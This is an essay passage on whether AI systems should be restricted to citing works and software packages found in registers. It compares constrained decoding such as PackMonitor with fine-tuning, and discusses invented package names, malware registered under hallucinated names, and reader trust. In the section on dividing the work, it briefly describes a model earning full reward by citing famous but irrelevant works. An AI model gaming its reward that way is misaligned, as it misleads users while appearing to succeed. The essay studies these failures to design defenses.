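The rule's weakness is that registers don't list every real work. A report from a regional health board may be missing from all of them, and the system would then treat it as invented. If software enforces the rule while the model writes, the model may be forced to cite a listed work instead of the right one.

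The system can partly solve this by labelling the report as unconfirmed, which preserves the lead but leaves the checking to the reader. Training can also help. When Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned models on programs that their incomplete checker accepted, 53–73% fewer runs hit the time limit, and the gap in correct programs between constrained and unconstrained writing narrowed. A model might similarly learn what its registers cover and return "no match" sooner.

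Existence is harder to guarantee in free prose, because the guarantee covers only the names that software recognises. For other names, only training makes the model less likely to invent them. The system could link every name it matches to a record and leave the others plain, but a reader may not notice a missing link.

New works and private people are also missing from the registers. Waiting a day may be enough for a preprint posted this morning, but waiting won't help with private people, so it makes more sense to limit the rule to published works and people with public identifiers. The model then has to learn not to merge two people who share a name, because no lookup will prevent that mistake.

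The last argument for training is that models keep improving, so the rule may soon be unnecessary. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested this with 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for something that contradicts a theorem or itself, while others named software that does not exist. The table gives the share of responses in which 17 open-weight models went along with the request:

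| Request | Models with up to 7 billion parameters | Models with 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 32% |
| Names plausible but nonexistent software | 88% | 61% |

A larger model is better at working out that a request is impossible, but a plausible name doesn't indicate whether anyone has published software under it. The models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, yet they went along with 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones. Only one of 1,547 responses to feasible requests was a wrongful refusal, so general caution was not the issue.

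These requests were harder than usual because the user supplied the false name, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models. Dasu and colleagues still conclude that models of any size need checks against registries. That seems right for anything published after a model's training data ends, because even a model with better recall can't have learned it in training.

Better models would make the rule more useful in one respect, because they would choose the right entry more often.

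### An error budget

An invented example shows the effect of those choices. Suppose users make 1,000 requests, each for one particular work. The register contains 95% of the requested works, and when the right entry is there, the system picks it 90% of the time.

If the system must always choose an entry, it gets 855 of the 950 covered requests right and 95 wrong. It also gets all 50 uncovered requests wrong. Now add a no-match outcome that catches 80% of the uncovered requests but wrongly rejects 5% of the covered ones:

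| Result | Forced choice | With a no-match outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right work | 855 | 812 |
| Real but wrong work | 145 | 100 |
| No reference given | 0 | 88 |
| Fabricated reference | 0 | 0 |

Neither system fabricates anything, so both would score perfectly on a test of whether their references are real. Allowing a no-match outcome loses about 43 right references and avoids about 45 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong reference does. If a right reference earns one point and abstaining earns none, the two systems score equally when a wrong reference loses about 0.96 points.

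Under the penalty rule from Kalai and colleagues, a 75% confidence threshold means that a wrong answer loses 3 points. Forced choice then scores 420 and the no-match version scores about 512. With no penalty, forced choice scores higher, at 855 compared with 812. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses 9 points and both versions score below zero, so a system this inaccurate should decline every request.

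The register's coverage affects the results more than any other number here. If the register contains only 60% of the works, forced choice gives 540 right references and 460 wrong ones. Allowing a no-match outcome reduces the wrong ones to 137 and loses only 27 right ones.

The assumed 80% catch rate is high, since GPT-5.4-mini caught only 45% of missing entries in one entity-linking test. But the budget also assumes that the system rejects covered requests at random. If it rejected only those it was about to get wrong, it would keep all 855 correct references and make about 58 errors. Training a model to detect when its choice is doubtful could therefore achieve more than the no-match outcome alone.

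### Software packages as a test case

Programmers install much of their code as packages, ready-made components fetched by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each name belongs to one package and anyone can look it up, so packages should be an easy case for the rule.

Models nevertheless invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports a test from April 2026 in which five models each answered about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were of packages that did not exist at the time. The leading models had barely improved since 2024, when the best model had a rate of 3.59% on the same questions and commercial models averaged 5.2%. The open-weight model in the test did about as well as the commercial ones, unlike in 2024. All five models had 104 invented names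 in common, so these errors are not random slips by one model. The test left out agents that can look packages up.

Even here, a failed lookup doesn't prove that a name was invented. Churilov counted a name as absent only if two lookup methods both failed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. An earlier version of the paper had relied on old lists and had mistaken some module names, which programmers use inside their code, for package names. Correcting these errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. Modules that come with a programming language are in no registry, so checking only the registry counts them as inventions. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that this overstated the rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

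PackMonitor applies the design rule directly. It watches the model's output for a command that installs a Python package, then uses constrained decoding to allow only names on PyPI's list of more than 700,000. Liu and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on two small models:

| | Original model | After fine-tuning | With PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, invented packages | 16.1% | 2.7% | 0% |
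| CodeLlama, invented packages | 26.3% | 10.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, coding tasks solved | 72.6% | 45.7% | 72.6% |
| CodeLlama, coding tasks solved | 18.3% | 4.3% | 18.3% |

After fine-tuning, the models still invented some package names and were much worse at coding. PackMonitor eliminated invented names without changing the coding scores, but answers took 7–28% longer. Retrieval was less dependable. When Djire and colleagues gave eight small models information from the package registries, invented names became less common in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

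The zeros in the table depend on a correct and complete list, and they apply only to install commands, not to the other files in which programmers list packages. Any real package also counts as a success, even if it is unsuitable. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 are a single edit away from a registered name. Blocking an invented name could easily lead a model to produce the similar registered name instead, and that package may do something else. Djire and colleagues therefore also score whether the suggested packages suit the task, and they give an empty list zero because a model can avoid inventing packages by recommending none.

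The most serious limit is that someone can register a name that models tend to invent and publish harmful code under it, because neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. The name then resolves, so the rule allows it. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented, or 1.1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

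An entry is only as trustworthy as the rule for admitting it. A cataloguer needs a publication that bears the name before making a record, whereas uploading a package creates both the package and its entry. Before installing anything, a system should also check the package's age, history and any malware reports, or accept only packages that somebody has reviewed. PackMonitor allows the second option, because an organisation can replace PyPI's list with its own.

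### Who would maintain the registers

Liu and colleagues needed only 21 seconds to prepare a list of three million names for PackMonitor, so a developer could repeat that every day. Deciding what belongs on the list and correcting it takes much more work, and people other than AI developers do most of it. Library staff write authority records, publishers describe their own articles, and Szeider thanks the DBLP team for maintaining the bibliography and letting others use it for free.

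Heavy use by AI systems would strain that arrangement. A service that wrote ten million references a day and looked each one up would send about 116 requests a second, while Churilov kept to one request a second per site. AI companies could download copies instead, but without frequent updates, their systems would reject new works and keep accepting withdrawn ones.

AI companies would gain the most, so they have the clearest reason to pay. But a register that depends on one group of funders may come to serve that group. AI companies might want more entries sooner, with less evidence for each. A register that charges publishers may leave out small presses. The people who decide on entries should be independent of whoever pays.

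The rule would also make an entry in the register more valuable. If chatbots cited only listed works, an author missing from the register would lose readers, and people who produce fake papers would have another reason to get them listed. Maintainers would need more staff to handle complaints from both sides. Reporting a problem can already be difficult. Churilov found that npm's security address no longer accepted outside reports, and that its support site directed them to a reward scheme unsuited to academic disclosures.

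AI systems could help register maintainers in return by sending them a list of titles that users often request but no register contains. Some would be real works that need an entry, but maintainers would still have to find evidence for each one, because a thousand chatbot users may all be asking for the same invented title.

### Whether readers would stop checking

A reference with a visible mark of verification may persuade readers that they needn't open it. Ordinary references already have some of this effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding reference links raised trust in the answers, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

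Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random links from other people's questions, though less than when the links were relevant. They checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and those who checked reported less trust. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) argues that a citation no longer gives people another chance to spot an error if they take its presence as evidence that the answer is correct.

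In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report the same reasoning from an interview about confidence labels. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In their experiment with 5,151 people, however, labels for confidence and sources had small effects on trust, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

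None of these experiments tested a label backed by an actual lookup, so its effect on how often readers check references is unknown. Suppose 5 of every 100 references are fabricated and 10 are unsupported, and readers check a tenth of them and catch every fault they check. Then 13.5 bad references get through. If the rule removes the fabrications but readers check half as often, 9.5 get through. As models fabricate less, the harm from reduced checking could outweigh the rule's benefit. If only 0.5 in 100 references were fabricated to begin with, 9.45 bad references would get through without the rule and 9.5 with it.

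The wording should therefore state what the lookup established. "Listed in Crossref; support for this claim not checked" is clumsier than "verified", but it doesn't suggest that anyone has read the article. Showing the relevant passage beside the claim would also make checking easier, and several people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted such excerpts.

More information may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that matched each claim in an AI-written answer to evidence in the source papers and marked unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when they edited it.

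Passing the job to another model has its own risk. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) found that citations in a prompt, real or fabricated, made seven models hallucinate more. Attaching fabricated citations to true claims raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points.

### Dividing the work

The arguments for the rule and for training mostly concern different tasks, so a system can use both. A reasonable division would be:

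| Task | Assigned to | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request and write the search | Training | The system asks the user for more detail |
| Establish that the work is listed and nobody has withdrawn it | Register | The system returns no match and names the registers it searched |
| Choose among the listed candidates, or reject them all | Training | The system shows the candidates to the user |
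| Copy the details | Software | The system leaves the reference out and reports an error |
| Block or label references with no entry | Software | A later check of the finished text looks for any that slipped through |
| Judge whether the source supports the claim | Training, with the passage shown to the reader | The system removes the claim or marks it as unsupported |

If the student asks for Kellner's article on ants and seeds, the model writes the query and the register returns the articles from 2011 and 2014. The request fits both, so the system shows them and asks which one the student means. Software then copies the chosen record into the reference list. In Szeider's test, copying records this way left no wrong details, but about 16% of the references were to the wrong paper. Developers should therefore put most of their training effort into teaching the model to choose a record or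 decline.

The reward has to match that aim. If developers reward a model for every reference that resolves, it can get the full reward by citing famous works that have little to do with the question. Developers should penalize a real but wrong reference at least as heavily as a fabricated one, since it is harder to notice, and should score a justified no-match answer above both.

The rule can be stricter for some uses than for others. For a court filing or an install command, software should block any reference that doesn't resolve, because a mistake can cause harm before anyone reads the source. A historian looking for forgotten pamphlets would be better off with a list that includes unconfirmed titles, each labeled as such, with a note of where the system searched.
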